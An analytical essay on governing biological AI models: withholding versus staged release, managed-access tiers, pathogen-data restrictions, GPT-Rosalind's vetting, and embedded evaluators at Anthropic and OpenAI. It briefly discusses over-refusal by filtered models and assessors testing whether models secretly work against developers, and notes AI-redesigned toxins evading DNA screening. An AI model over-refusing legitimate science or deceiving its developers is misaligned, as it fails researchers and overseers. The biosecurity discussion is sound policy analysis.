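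These harms are probably greater than those of withholding an AI model. A secrecy order could stop a company from selling its invention, whereas a developer that withholds a model can still use it and sell access. The harm to outsiders is more similar in the two cases. Firms with government research contracts could ask permission to share secret inventions with military suppliers, and Gross found no detectable loss of citations for these firms. They differed from other firms in many ways, but the result is some evidence that limited sharing can avoid part of the harm of secrecy.

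### The value of delay

Withholding a model usually only buys time. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Open or Closed Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the computational biologist Alfonso Valencia argues that fear of bioterrorism was an unconvincing reason to withhold AlphaFold 3, because other scientists would reproduce it within months. But a few months can be valuable if the danger is large enough. Withholding pays if

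T(r − b) + D > C

Here T is the number of months until an open equivalent exists, r is the expected harm avoided each month, and b is the benefit lost each month. D is the value of defences built during the delay, such as vaccines or better screening of DNA orders, and C is the cost of others duplicating the work to make their own version. If an open equivalent already exists, T is zero and there is nothing to gain by withholding.

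The table applies the formula to two imaginary tools. All the numbers are invented.

| | Low-risk tool | High-risk tool |
|---|---|---|
| Months until an open equivalent (T) | 6 | 12 |
| Harm avoided per month (r) | $0.1 million | $50 million |
| Benefit lost per month (b) | $3 million | $5 million |
| Defences built (D) | $1 million | $60 million |
| T(r − b) + D | −$16.4 million | $600 million |
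| Duplicated work (C) | $20 million | $20 million |
| Net value of withholding | −$36.4 million | $580 million |

Withholding the low-risk tool is a mistake even if copying it costs nothing, and a longer delay makes the mistake worse. Withholding the high-risk tool would be worthwhile even if a copy appeared after one month and nobody built any defences. Valencia was probably right about AlphaFold 3, but mainly because r was probably smaller than b, not because of the speed of copying. DeepMind's own consultation had found that the benefits far outweighed the added biosecurity risk.

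The result for the high-risk tool depends heavily on a probability that nobody can measure. The $50 million comes from assuming that releasing the tool would create a 1 in 2,000 chance each month of a disaster costing $100 billion. If the monthly chance were 1 in 100,000, r would be $1 million, and withholding would lose $8 million overall. The break-even chance is about 1 in 60,000 a month, 30 times lower than the assumed one. Experts' estimates could easily differ by more than that, so a developer that claims to have done this calculation should publish its assumptions.

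D is also uncertain. Delay has no defensive value if nobody uses the time to prepare. The *International AI Safety Report* finds little concrete evidence on how well most defences against AI-related harm work. Some defenders may need the model to prepare, so withholding it from them would reduce D.

Partial access can change whether keeping a model's weights private is worthwhile. If the developer of the high-risk tool with the 1 in 100,000 chance offers it through a website that preserves four-fifths of the benefits and prevents nine-tenths of the harm, the left side of the formula becomes 12 × (0.9 − 1) + 60 = $58.8 million. This is well above the $20 million cost of duplicated work, so keeping the weights private is now worthwhile, although withholding the tool completely was not.

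### Opening in stages

Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) makes perhaps the best case against long-term withholding, while accepting most of the security argument. It agrees that misuse is a real danger, that release is irreversible and that developers should not release weights indiscriminately. But it argues that closed development concentrates expertise in a few companies and leaves everyone else less able to understand or govern AI. It also points out that society builds defences by working with capable models. The paper therefore recommends that developers widen access in steps, for example from vetted defenders to a monitored service and eventually to open weights, choosing "the most open option the evidence supports" at each step.

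On this view, whether a model is safe to release depends partly on the world around it. Tse and colleagues also argue that a model too dangerous for a society with weak defences could be acceptable for one with strong defences. A model that is too risky to release today may be safe to release in two years, even if it hasn't changed.

Thinking Machines Lab released its open-weight model, Inkling, after running internal tests, giving four outside organisations early access and studying what the model could do after hostile fine-tuning. It concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models. This was a fairly easy case, because Inkling was not among the most capable models. GLM-5.3, a Z.AI model with dual-use risks, is a better example of staged release. Tse and colleagues report that vetted security partners tested it first, then access was broadened,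 and the weights were released only after safety evaluations were complete.

Staged release keeps more options open than immediate release and loses fewer benefits than permanent secrecy. But the developer usually decides when the evidence is good enough, and can prolong testing to keep profiting from a closed model or end it early to gain publicity. Developers could reduce this problem by announcing in advance which results would lead to the next stage and when they will review the decision.

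### Rules that fall harder on open models

Governments could also require developers to withhold risky models or make them pay for harm. Bommasani and colleagues warn in their brief that such rules can hurt open developers more, even if they apply to everyone. For example, a law might make developers liable for whatever people do with modified versions of their models. A company that hosts its model can monitor and block users, but a university that has published weights can do neither. *Considerations for governing open foundation models*, a later paper in *Science* by Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), adds that most proposals don't mention open models by name, so lawmakers may not notice the uneven effect.

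A rule that burdens open models more than closed ones isn't always unfair. If open weights are more dangerous because nobody can control them, a rule aimed at that danger should affect them more. The fairness objection is much stronger when the marginal risk is low, because the rule then removes a competitor and a research tool while attackers use something equivalent. The objection matters particularly in biology, where universities build most of the published models and may be unable to take legal risks that a large company could.

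Bommasani and colleagues therefore prefer to act at later choke points where possible. For example, companies that make DNA to order can check who their customers are and what they are ordering. These checks work whether a design came from an open model, a closed model or no model at all, and they place no burden on model developers. Bettelheim and Owens report that researchers warn AI can produce sequences that screening software misses, so screening can't fully replace care over releases. But better screening lowers r for every model, including those that developers have already released and can't recall.

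## Managed access: giving vetted users limited use

A developer that considers a model too risky to publish can still let some people use it. Under managed access, the level of access depends on who the users are and how risky the model is. One lab might be able to download the weights, while another can only query the model through a website.

Hosted access and managed access often go together, but a website that anyone can use without checks is hosted and not managed. Managed access also differs from a closed consortium, which chooses members for what they can contribute, not for how safely they would use the model. For example, the AISB Network looks for drug companies with thousands of useful protein structures, so a careful lab with nothing to offer would not get in. Google DeepMind's application form for the AlphaFold 3 weights is a borderline case because the company vets every applicant,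 but mainly to keep out commercial users.

### The NTI framework

In January 2026, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological security, published *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*. In it, Carter and Butchello (2026) sort tools into four risk levels and recommend who should have access at each. They drew on six case studies, interviews with 15 people and a workshop.

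| Risk level | Example | Who may have the full model | Who may use a hosted version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | A model that predicts whether a protein will interact with other proteins or small molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | A general model trained on a wide range of protein or DNA sequences, with no laboratory validation | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | A model that redesigns one virus used in gene therapy so that it evades the immune system | Legitimate users with a reason to use it | Identifiable, legitimate users |
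| 4, high | A model trained on genomes of high-risk pathogens and validated with new experiments on how variants behave | Legitimate users with a specific project that needs it | Legitimate users with a reason to use it |

The checks become stricter at each step:

- **Identifiable, legitimate users** pass an automated check of their email address or phone number and show that they belong to a relevant institution or group.
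- **Users with a reason** also speak to someone by phone or video, or show government identification. They need some link to the scientific community, such as publications or a company with a relevant mission.
- **Users with a specific project** also provide evidence of it, such as a grant document, or the name of a colleague who knows their plans.

Carter and Butchello took these checks from companies that make DNA to order, which ask more of customers who order sequences resembling those of a pathogen or toxin. These companies often go further than the NTI framework, for example by requiring a biosafety officer's signature. This makes sense because they ship physical material, while a model only produces information.

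To choose a level, a developer considers how someone could misuse the tool. The level can rise if the tool was trained or validated on new experimental data, can produce designs very unlike anything in nature, or can work across many kinds of organism. Carter and Butchello would prefer a full assessment by biosecurity experts but accept that many developers can't get one. Epoch AI's figures suggest that most developers would begin with nothing in place.

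### Why hosted access allows lighter checks

The last two columns of the table show that, at every level above the lowest, a hosted tool needs only the checks the full model would need one level down.

The main reason for managed access is that the host can still screen requests, notice when someone sends an unusual number of them, ask that person for more information and close the account.

Weights can also spread beyond vetted users. Suppose each lab that holds a copy has a 1% chance of leaking it each year. With 50 labs, the chance of at least one leak that year is about 40%, and with 200 labs it is about 87%. Carter and Butchello therefore recommend licences that forbid further sharing at levels 3 and 4. They also suggest letting approved users work with the weights on a protected system that prevents downloading.

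These looser requirements for hosted tools are justified only if the monitoring works, and Carter and Butchello acknowledge that many monitoring methods are underdeveloped. A level 2 tool could be on a website that doesn't check who its users are, so the host might block a suspicious request without knowing who sent it. A developer that can't afford to monitor its website should probably use the stricter column for hosted access too.

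### Three tools

Under the framework, a protein interaction predictor is at level 1, so its developer can publish everything under an ordinary open-source licence. AlphaFold 3 and OpenFold3 are much more powerful than a simple scoring tool, but they also predict how proteins interact with other molecules, so they would probably be at or near level 1. If so, the framework gives little reason to vet people who want the AlphaFold 3 weights.

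A general protein design model is at level 2 if nobody has validated it in the laboratory. Anyone could use it through a website, but people who wanted the weights would have to register with an institutional email address or explain their affiliation. They could pass the weights on only to other identifiable, legitimate users. Registration would achieve little if an equally good model were already public.

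The model might move up to level 3 if the developer showed that it could design working proteins very unlike natural ones. A laboratory test doesn't change what the model can do, but it shows everyone, including attackers, that the designs work, which is a reason for more caution. However, tying the level to test results also lets a developer keep a model at a lower level by not testing it. Developers should treat a lack of testing as uncertainty about the risk, not as evidence that the risk is low.

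A model trained on high-risk pathogen data and validated with new experiments is at level 4. A vaccine researcher who wanted to use it online would have to confirm her identity, show her link to the scientific community and give a reason for using it. To get the weights, she would also have to document her project. She could not share them with a colleague at another university, who would have to apply separately even to check her results.

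### Limiting data instead of models

A second proposal would restrict some of the data that developers use to train models. Bloomfield, Black and colleagues made this proposal in *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (*Science*, February 2026). Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues set out a version with five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs) in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026). These levels don't correspond to laboratory biosafety levels, despite the similar name.

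| Level | Data | Main control |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | All other biological data, which is the vast majority | None |
| BDL-1 | Sequences and protein structures of viruses that infect animals, plants or fungi | Managed access, with logs and download limits |
| BDL-2 | Data on how viruses that could cause animal pandemics cross between species, survive in the environment or avoid detection | Verified identity |
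| BDL-3 | Data on how viruses likely to infect humans spread, cause disease, evade immunity or resist treatment | Approval of each use |
| BDL-4 | Data on changes that make potential pandemic viruses spread more easily, cause worse disease or evade immunity better than known natural strains | Screening in advance |

At the two highest levels, researchers would work in a trusted research environment. They would send their code to a secure computer that holds the data and take away only results that had passed a check. Health researchers already use such systems, including OpenSAFELY in England, to study patient records, but not to train large AI models.

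Bloomfield and colleagues focus on data because computing power and code are widely available, while new pathogen data are expensive and take expertise to produce. Data also affect what a model can do. When some of these researchers further trained the filtered model Evo 2 on data from viruses that infect humans, it became better at predicting which variants of the COVID-19 virus would escape immunity.

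If dangerous data were hard to get, undoing data filtering would cost far more than the $80 it took for protein models, and developers could release more models openly.

Controls on data can also limit who uses the models trained on it. Bloomfield and colleagues want trusted research environments to prevent researchers from taking out the weights of models trained on highly hazardous data. Often, then, only approved users could run a model trained on a BDL-4 dataset.

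The proposal covers only new data. Bloomfield and colleagues say little about why, but they want to control data before AI developers can get it, and nobody can recall sequences that thousands of people have already downloaded. Restricting existing data would also disrupt current research. However, leaving it unrestricted means the rules would become more effective only as new data became better than existing data.

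BDL-1 is the weakest part of the proposal because scientists have already published enormous numbers of viral sequences, and one more from a familiar family would add little to a model. The case is much stronger for BDL-3 and BDL-4, where the data link changes in a virus to changes in its behavior. These data are scarcer and, Bloomfield and colleagues argue, probably more useful for creating dangerous abilities. They acknowledge that several models predict viral fitness from sequences alone. If that approach keeps improving, the levels will need revision.

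Outbreaks are another difficulty. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions for any pathogen causing a significant, ongoing outbreak, because fast sharing saves lives. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), a commentary by an academic at the University of Virginia, points out that the pressure to share outbreak data quickly conflicts with tiered access. The exemption would also make data public permanently, and some of the most sensitive data could be released just when many people were studying the pathogen.

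### GPT-Rosalind

OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind is the most prominent general scientific model under managed access. OpenAI opened the model's preview to eligible organisations worldwide in June 2026, according to Tech Times' *GPT-Rosalind Drug Discovery Update* (2026). It ended the preview stage in September, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Rosalind-5.5* (2026).

During the preview, OpenAI's *Request access* page listed three kinds of requirement. An organisation had to do legitimate research with a clear public benefit. It needed procedures for reporting misconduct and preventing misuse by insiders, with a named person responsible for safety. It had to give access only to approved staff and protect their accounts. The person who applied also had to pass a government ID check.

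OpenAI says approved organisations now get one of two tiers of access to Rosalind. The Discovery tier is for everyday work, such as analysing data and planning experiments, and uses the GPT-5.5 version. The Research tier is for more advanced biology and includes a GPT-6 version, which OpenAI offers to a limited set of organisations. OpenAI monitors Discovery users, whom it has vetted less, more strictly than Research users.

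OpenAI relies heavily on vetting to prevent misuse of GPT-Rosalind-5.5. According to the *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (June 2026), OpenAI trained the model to answer sophisticated biology questions that GPT-5.5 sometimes refuses. It still refuses malicious requests that would meaningfully help someone make a biological weapon. OpenAI looks for misuse and can withdraw access, but it did not give Rosalind the automated monitoring that blocks unsafe answers from its main models in real time. If a malicious user passed the vetting, OpenAI might therefore notice only after the model had answered.

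Vetting works better against outsiders than insiders. The FBI concluded that the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people, came from Bruce Ivins, a scientist at a US Army biodefence laboratory. He would probably have passed every check in the NTI table. OpenAI's requirement for controls on insiders addresses this risk, but depends on each customer applying them well.

In OpenAI's tests, GPT-Rosalind-5.5 scored 63.2% on questions about real laboratory experiments, compared with 55.8% for GPT-5.5. Tech Times reports a smaller gap in medicinal chemistry, 27.5% against 25.1%, and says Rosalind used 31% fewer tokens (the pieces of text a model processes) for genomics analyses. These gains are useful, but a chemist without access to Rosalind is not far behind. Access matters much more to someone whose questions GPT-5.5 refuses.

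The gap could grow with newer versions. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (October 2026) added tests of dual-use biology, including one on how coronaviruses enter cells.

OpenAI also runs a biodefence programme, described in *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*, that offers free access to developers who build defences against biological threats, and separate access to selected agencies of the US and allied governments. Fourth Eon Biosecurity, for example, is testing Rosalind for screening DNA orders. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which helped to pay for SKYCovione, also has access for its work on developing vaccines faster.

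OpenAI's *Rosalind Biodefense Program* invites applications from qualified academics, nonprofits, government-affiliated groups and small or medium-sized companies anywhere in the world. It gives priority to projects that plan to share their results widely. Giving defenders access makes better use of the time gained by withholding a model from general release.

### Sharing the data behind a *Science* paper

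A smaller scheme manages access to the data and code from one scientific paper. Researchers led by Microsoft used AI protein design tools to redesign dangerous proteins, such as the poison ricin, and found that some of the new versions got past the software DNA companies use to screen orders. *The Paraphrase Project* describes how Wittmann and colleagues then worked with four DNA companies to test and improve that software. They published the study in *Science* in October 2025, after companies had widely adopted the improvements.

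Publishing everything could still have helped people evade screening. The researchers consulted government agencies, biosecurity organisations and policy experts, who disagreed. Some wanted full transparency so that others could reproduce the work. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes the compromise, in which a nonprofit, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), holds the sensitive material in tiers, from low-risk summaries to the most sensitive software. Applicants tell IBBIS who they are, where they work and how they plan to use the material. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request, and approved users sign an agreement that includes a duty of confidentiality.

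Under the arrangement, IBBIS can declassify material once the danger has passed, and another trusted organisation would take over if IBBIS closed. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to run the scheme permanently.

As far as Microsoft knows, *Science* was the first leading journal to formally endorse tiered access for dangerous information. This arrangement was better than the one *Nature* made for AlphaFold 3, because an outside body, not the developer, decides who gets the material. But it would be expensive to copy for every paper, and few universities could endow a permanent scheme for one dataset.

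### GISAID

GISAID, a database of virus genomes that began with influenza, has managed access on a much larger scale. Carter and Butchello note that users must register with an institutional email address and accept its terms. These terms are mainly meant to protect the scientists and countries that supply data, not to prevent weapons development. Users must credit the suppliers and may not pass the sequences on to people who haven't registered. Many countries that might not have shared their data openly were willing to share it on these terms, and GISAID became the main source of coronavirus genomes during the pandemic.

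Scientists have complained about GISAID's terms and the way it enforces them. In early 2021 hundreds signed an open letter asking colleagues to put coronavirus genomes in fully open databases, because GISAID's ban on resharing them made some research harder. In 2023 GISAID temporarily locked out a group of scientists who had analysed genetic data from the Wuhan market where many early COVID-19 patients had worked or shopped. It said they had broken its terms, which they denied. Researchers who depend on a database can't easily challenge the organisation that runs it if that organisation also decides whether they have broken its rules.

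### What managed access costs

Delay is mainly a drawback of stricter review, which the NTI framework reserves for a small number of tools. Committees at the US National Institutes of Health decide who may see individual people's genetic data. Bloomfield and colleagues report that these committees can take months, that scientists have found some decisions arbitrary or unclear, and that appeals are difficult or impossible. Light checks, like those for the AlphaFold 3 weights, are much faster.

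Legitimacy checks tend to favour people at rich, established institutions. Carter and Butchello's interviewees worried especially about researchers in poorer countries and at new or unusual organisations. A retired virologist or an independent programmer may have no institutional email address. One interviewee pointed out that some scientists may not want to identify themselves, for fear that their research interests could lose them funding or make them a target of intimidation.

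OpenAI's rules have similar effects. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research labs* announced a plan that lets academic labs at US universities apply for free access. Labs elsewhere need a business agreement with OpenAI or a place in the biodefence programme. A small lab in Kenya or Peru may do excellent work but lack a formal system for managing insider risk.

Someone has to check applications for as long as the tool is available. If a level 3 check takes an hour, a tool with 1,500 applicants a year needs nearly one full-time employee for the checks alone. The small organisations in Carter and Butchello's case studies also mentioned hosting and legal fees. US national laboratories were confident they could handle the upkeep, but some foreign scientists might not want to depend on a US government platform.

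Universities have little reason to take on managed access. A University of Virginia academic who serves on promotion and tenure committees writes in *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* that it took years to persuade such committees to value open-source software. Most committees still wouldn't count a managed release as a comparable achievement. Many journals and funders also require open data and tools, so a scientist who restricts access may find it harder to publish.

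A model that refuses dangerous requests will also refuse some harmless ones, and even an accurate filter can block far more harmless questions than harmful ones. Suppose people ask a model a million biology questions, ten of them with harmful intent. A filter that catches 90% of the harmful questions and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest will stop nine harmful questions and about 10,000 harmless ones. These numbers are invented, but the imbalance would be similar for any rare threat.

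According to OpenAI's system card, the company trained a separate model not to refuse sophisticated biology questions, which is indirect evidence that over-refusal is a problem. The card doesn't report how often GPT-5.5 refuses legitimate biology questions, so the size of the problem is unclear. *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* describes how vetted organisations can also use OpenAI's main models for biology. They must report any suspected misuse to OpenAI within 24 hours, and OpenAI can suspend their access at its sole discretion without a refund.

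Managed access lets vetted scientists repeat a study, but readers who fail the vetting have to trust them. A confidentiality agreement may also prevent a scientist who finds an error from publishing the data that prove it. The free academic plan for GPT-Rosalind doesn't include the programming interface, which makes it harder for a lab to test the model on thousands of cases automatically. Carter and Butchello want developers to accept peer review and replication as legitimate reasons for access whenever possible. This would help only if replicators may also publish what they find.

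### Making vetting fairer and cheaper

Several of these drawbacks come from poor administration and are avoidable. Bloomfield and colleagues propose that the US Congress create an independent Pathogen Data Board to write clear rules about which data belong at which level. Scientists would classify their own data before collecting them, and a committee would review the classification within a guaranteed time. Anyone who disagreed could appeal to an independent body. The rules would cover companies as well as researchers with government grants, because much of the relevant work happens outside government-funded institutions.

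These safeguards go well beyond what OpenAI offers. OpenAI tells applicants who want to question a decision on GPT-Rosalind to follow the instructions in their notice or contact support. The biodefence programme gives no detailed feedback on rejected proposals, though applicants can revise and resubmit them. A company has no general duty to sell to everyone, and some secrecy about why applicants are refused makes the system harder to cheat. But as scientists come to depend on such models, a refusal could affect a career as much as a rejected grant application does. A short explanation and a second review by someone who wasn't involved in the first would improve the process with little extra work.

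Accepting different kinds of evidence can reduce exclusion. Under the NTI framework, a person without a well-known employer can show membership of a relevant group or give a reasonable explanation of an affiliation. Carter and Butchello report one interviewee's view that people, not only software, should review applications. Human review costs more and can be biased too, so reviewers would need to apply written criteria consistently.

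Sharing the work would lower the cost of upkeep. Carter and Butchello recommend that funders pay for platforms that host many tools and check users on behalf of the developers. If ten tools at the same risk level accepted one check, a researcher who needed all ten would apply only once. A funder or research network that already knows its members could vet them especially cheaply. However, one mistaken approval would give the wrong person access to all ten tools, so a shared platform would need to check users more carefully than a single developer would.

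Trusted research environments can also help with replication. Some keep a public log of every analysis run on the data. Outsiders can't see the data, but they can see how many analyses a team tried before it found the result it published. Ordinary open release doesn't provide this information. To address the University of Virginia academic's separate complaint about incentives, universities and journals need to give credit for well-run managed releases.

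Hosted access can let more people use a model than publishing only the weights would. A lab that can't afford suitable computers, or has nobody who can install the software, gets little from a free download. Carter and Butchello therefore distinguish a model's openness from its accessibility, and their interviewees praised Galaxy, a service that lets biologists run analysis tools online. Some hosted services also let users fine-tune a model on their own data without receiving the weights.

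This is a good reply to the charge that managed access only helps rich institutions, but only if hosting is cheap and the checks are light. A level 2 tool on a free website would reach almost everyone with an internet connection, but a scientist who can't prove her identity or her link to the scientific community couldn't use a level 4 tool, however little computing power she needs. A developer can also offer a low-risk model both as a download and on a website, so the benefits of hosting are not a reason to withhold its weights.

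## Transparency and oversight under open and closed release

Transparency is what outsiders can know about a model. Oversight is the power to check a model and correct it, for example by repairing a fault, restricting its use or switching it off. OpenAI can withdraw a lab's access to GPT-Rosalind, but the lab can't look inside the model or make OpenAI fix it. A model can have transparency without oversight, or oversight without transparency, though people who argue about release often treat the two as the same thing.

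| | Someone can halt or correct it | Nobody can halt every copy |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders can inspect it | A hosted model with public training data and fixed versions for testing | OpenFold3, with public weights and data |
| Outsiders can't inspect it | IsoDDE, which Isomorphic Labs can switch off | A closed model whose weights someone has stolen |

Anyone can study OpenFold3, but anyone who has downloaded a faulty version can also keep using it. IsoDDE's developer can withdraw a faulty version, but outsiders can't study the model. A closed consortium's model may have both weaknesses. Outsiders can't inspect AISB-1-Fed, and because the companies that trained it own its weights, none of them can switch off the others' copies unless their contract provides for a recall.

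Usually only the owner can halt a closed model, so the owner's incentives matter. If IsoDDE places molecules wrongly, Isomorphic Labs wastes its own money on bad drug candidates and will want to fix the problem. It would have less reason to act if the harm fell on other people. Outside oversight is therefore most valuable for risks the owner doesn't bear, such as misuse.

### Failures that only members see

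Fewer people look for faults in a consortium's closed model than in an open one. Suppose a model fails badly on one project in 500. If five member companies each try it on 20 projects, the chance that at least one of them encounters the fault is about 18%. If outside labs try it on another 1,900 projects, the chance rises to about 98%.

A member that finds a fault also has reasons not to report it, since the other members are its competitors and it gains an advantage if they keep trusting a bad prediction. Outsiders found AlphaFold 3's weakness on unfamiliar molecules within three months of getting the weights, but nobody outside the AISB Network can test AISB-1-Fed in the same way. Still, drug companies make and test the compounds they care about, so they should eventually notice errors that affect their own projects.

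The largest AI companies have also become more secretive. Stanford HAI's *Universities Must Reclaim AI Research for the Public Good* (2025) reports that Google DeepMind has introduced six-month embargoes and stricter internal review of papers to protect its competitive advantage. In Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, part of an index that grades developers on what they disclose, OpenAI scored zero for explaining how it acquires training data. OpenAI had said only that the data came from the public internet, partners, users and human trainers, which isn't enough for an outsider to tell whether a test question was in the training set.

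### Control in few hands

The owner of the best model decides who may use it, at what price and for which diseases. The think tank Chatham House argues that closed AI concentrates this kind of control, and that governments should make dispersing it a goal in itself, much as antitrust policy does. It also warns that licensing AI developers could favour large companies, which can most easily afford to comply.

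Open weights let a lab that studies a neglected tropical disease fine-tune a model cheaply, even if no drug company is interested. But somebody still has to pay to train the original model, and whoever pays has a say in what to build, as at OpenFold. Chatham House cites BLOOM, an open language model that more than 1,000 researchers helped to build, as evidence that wider participation is possible. Training a leading general model has become far more expensive since BLOOM came out in 2022, so the example is more encouraging for biology, where most models are still small.

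### Collusion

Companies that meet to build a model together can also agree not to compete. On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. According to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development, which would make subscriptions less valuable. They want to represent paying subscribers across the United States.

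Much of the alleged coordination took place in public. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging AI companies to slow down together for safety. Leaders of the other three companies said publicly the same day that they agreed. The subscribers allege that this amounted to an illegal agreement and that it harms consumers, and a court would have to decide both points. Under US law, companies that say or do similar things have not necessarily made an agreement, so the subscribers will probably need stronger evidence than the public statements.

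The case also matters for dangerous scientific models, because a competitor or customer could sue developers on similar grounds for agreeing to withhold them. Such an agreement could delay an open equivalent for longer than one developer could alone. Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow waiver for safety discussions, while OpenAI's Sam Altman said companies did not need to wait for one. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Senator Josh Hawley ruled out supporting an exemption because the companies could use it to stifle competition.

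Ordinary research consortia have more protection from antitrust claims. A 1984 US law, which Congress later extended to joint production, requires courts to weigh a joint research venture's benefits against its harm to competition. Ventures that notify the government can also limit any damages to the actual loss, instead of the usual three times the loss. The government then publishes the members' names and the venture's general purpose, which gives the public a little information about a closed consortium but none about how well its model works. The protection doesn't cover everything members might agree on, and an agreement to delay a product would be much harder to defend than an agreement to develop one.

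### What open release gives up

A developer that publishes a model's weights loses the ability to record how people use it. Anthropic could report possible misuse of its models for biological weapons because it runs them on its own systems. Nobody has a similar record for downloaded copies of OpenFold3. After an accident or attack, investigators might never learn whether an open model had played a part, which would also make it harder to judge how dangerous such models are.

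Many users want the privacy that open models allow. A drug company that runs a model on its own machines doesn't reveal its secret compounds to anyone. Logging the use of open models would remove this privacy, which is one of their main advantages, and a malicious user could disable the logging.

Open release also makes responsibility for harm harder to assign. The Apache 2.0 license disclaims most liability, and a harmful version of a model may include changes by several developers. New EU product liability rules, which apply from 9 December 2026, treat software as a product but exclude free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A university that posts a model for free would probably not be liable under these rules, but a company that builds the model into a commercial product could be.

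A developer can't recall open weights once they are released. If it finds a serious error, it can publish a corrected version, but some labs will keep using the old one without knowing. Numbered versions, a public list of known faults and a mailing list for users would help with honest mistakes. They won't stop deliberate misuse, and screening DNA orders is a better remedy for that.

### Evaluators inside the company

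A company can let outsiders check a closed model without publishing it by giving a few of them internal access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had begun receiving "employee-like access". *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that the six METR researchers get company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors.

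Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

Two METR reports from November show what reviewers can do with deep access. For one of them, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR used private data to check Anthropic's assessment of its models. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Readers of Anthropic's public report could not have checked this themselves.

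METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) covers how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. For this assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, which is much broader than the categories it had announced in October. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and describe what was missing, but readers have to trust much of its reasoning without seeing the evidence.

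A committee of the UK Parliament then asked Anthropic for the full text. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland refused on 4 December in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026). White says the missing information is commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers, but accepts that the redactions make METR's work hard to verify. The committee's chair replied the same day in a letter with the same title (Byrne, 2026), asking for a confidential copy by 11 December.

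Byrne has the better argument, because Anthropic's concern is about competitors, and a confidential copy for a committee would reach them only if someone leaked it. The committee, which can press for new laws, hasn't seen the evidence that METR has seen, and METR can't make Anthropic change anything.

In November, OpenAI announced its own programme with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* set out the terms for two of the organisations. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes the plans for all four.

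| Assessor | Subject | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers | Can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo Research establishes it independently |
| Transluce | OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour | Can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Covers only that run at first |
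| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce says its access isn't comparable. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, complained that only two of the groups seem able to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

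Some of the terms are quite good. Transluce will report which access requests OpenAI refused, and will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. That committee is a better recipient than OpenAI's managers, but it is still part of the Foundation, which controls the company.

### Can the overseer stay independent?

An overseer that depends on a company may come to share its views, which political scientists call capture. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff, that it is too close to Anthropic socially, and that Anthropic can take away any authority it has. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Gyges thinks accounting rules on independence would probably disqualify METR from auditing Anthropic.

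Gyges wrote this a month before Anthropic published its terms. METR has since publicly disagreed with Anthropic about the early-warning threshold, which is some evidence against capture. According to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR also takes no payment for its assessments, although companies give it access and free use of their models. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends. Goodfire's independence is less clear. Mowshowitz thinks its role looks much like contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI considered buying it for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

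Gyges' strongest point is that evaluators invited by an AI company lack the authority of bank examiners. Anthropic compares its arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place in large banks, but unlike a bank, an AI company can ask its evaluators to leave. An evaluator that wants to keep its access therefore has a reason to be lenient. A law that guaranteed access would remove this pressure, but it would not guarantee good oversight. The 2008 financial crisis happened even though US regulators had examiners inside the largest banks.

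### Scientific models without an assessor

The subjects that OpenAI has assigned to its assessors mainly concern whether general models deceive people or evade control, and none is a specialised scientific model. Anthropic also works with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, to evaluate its general models. Neither Isomorphic Labs nor the AISB Network appears to have a comparable arrangement.

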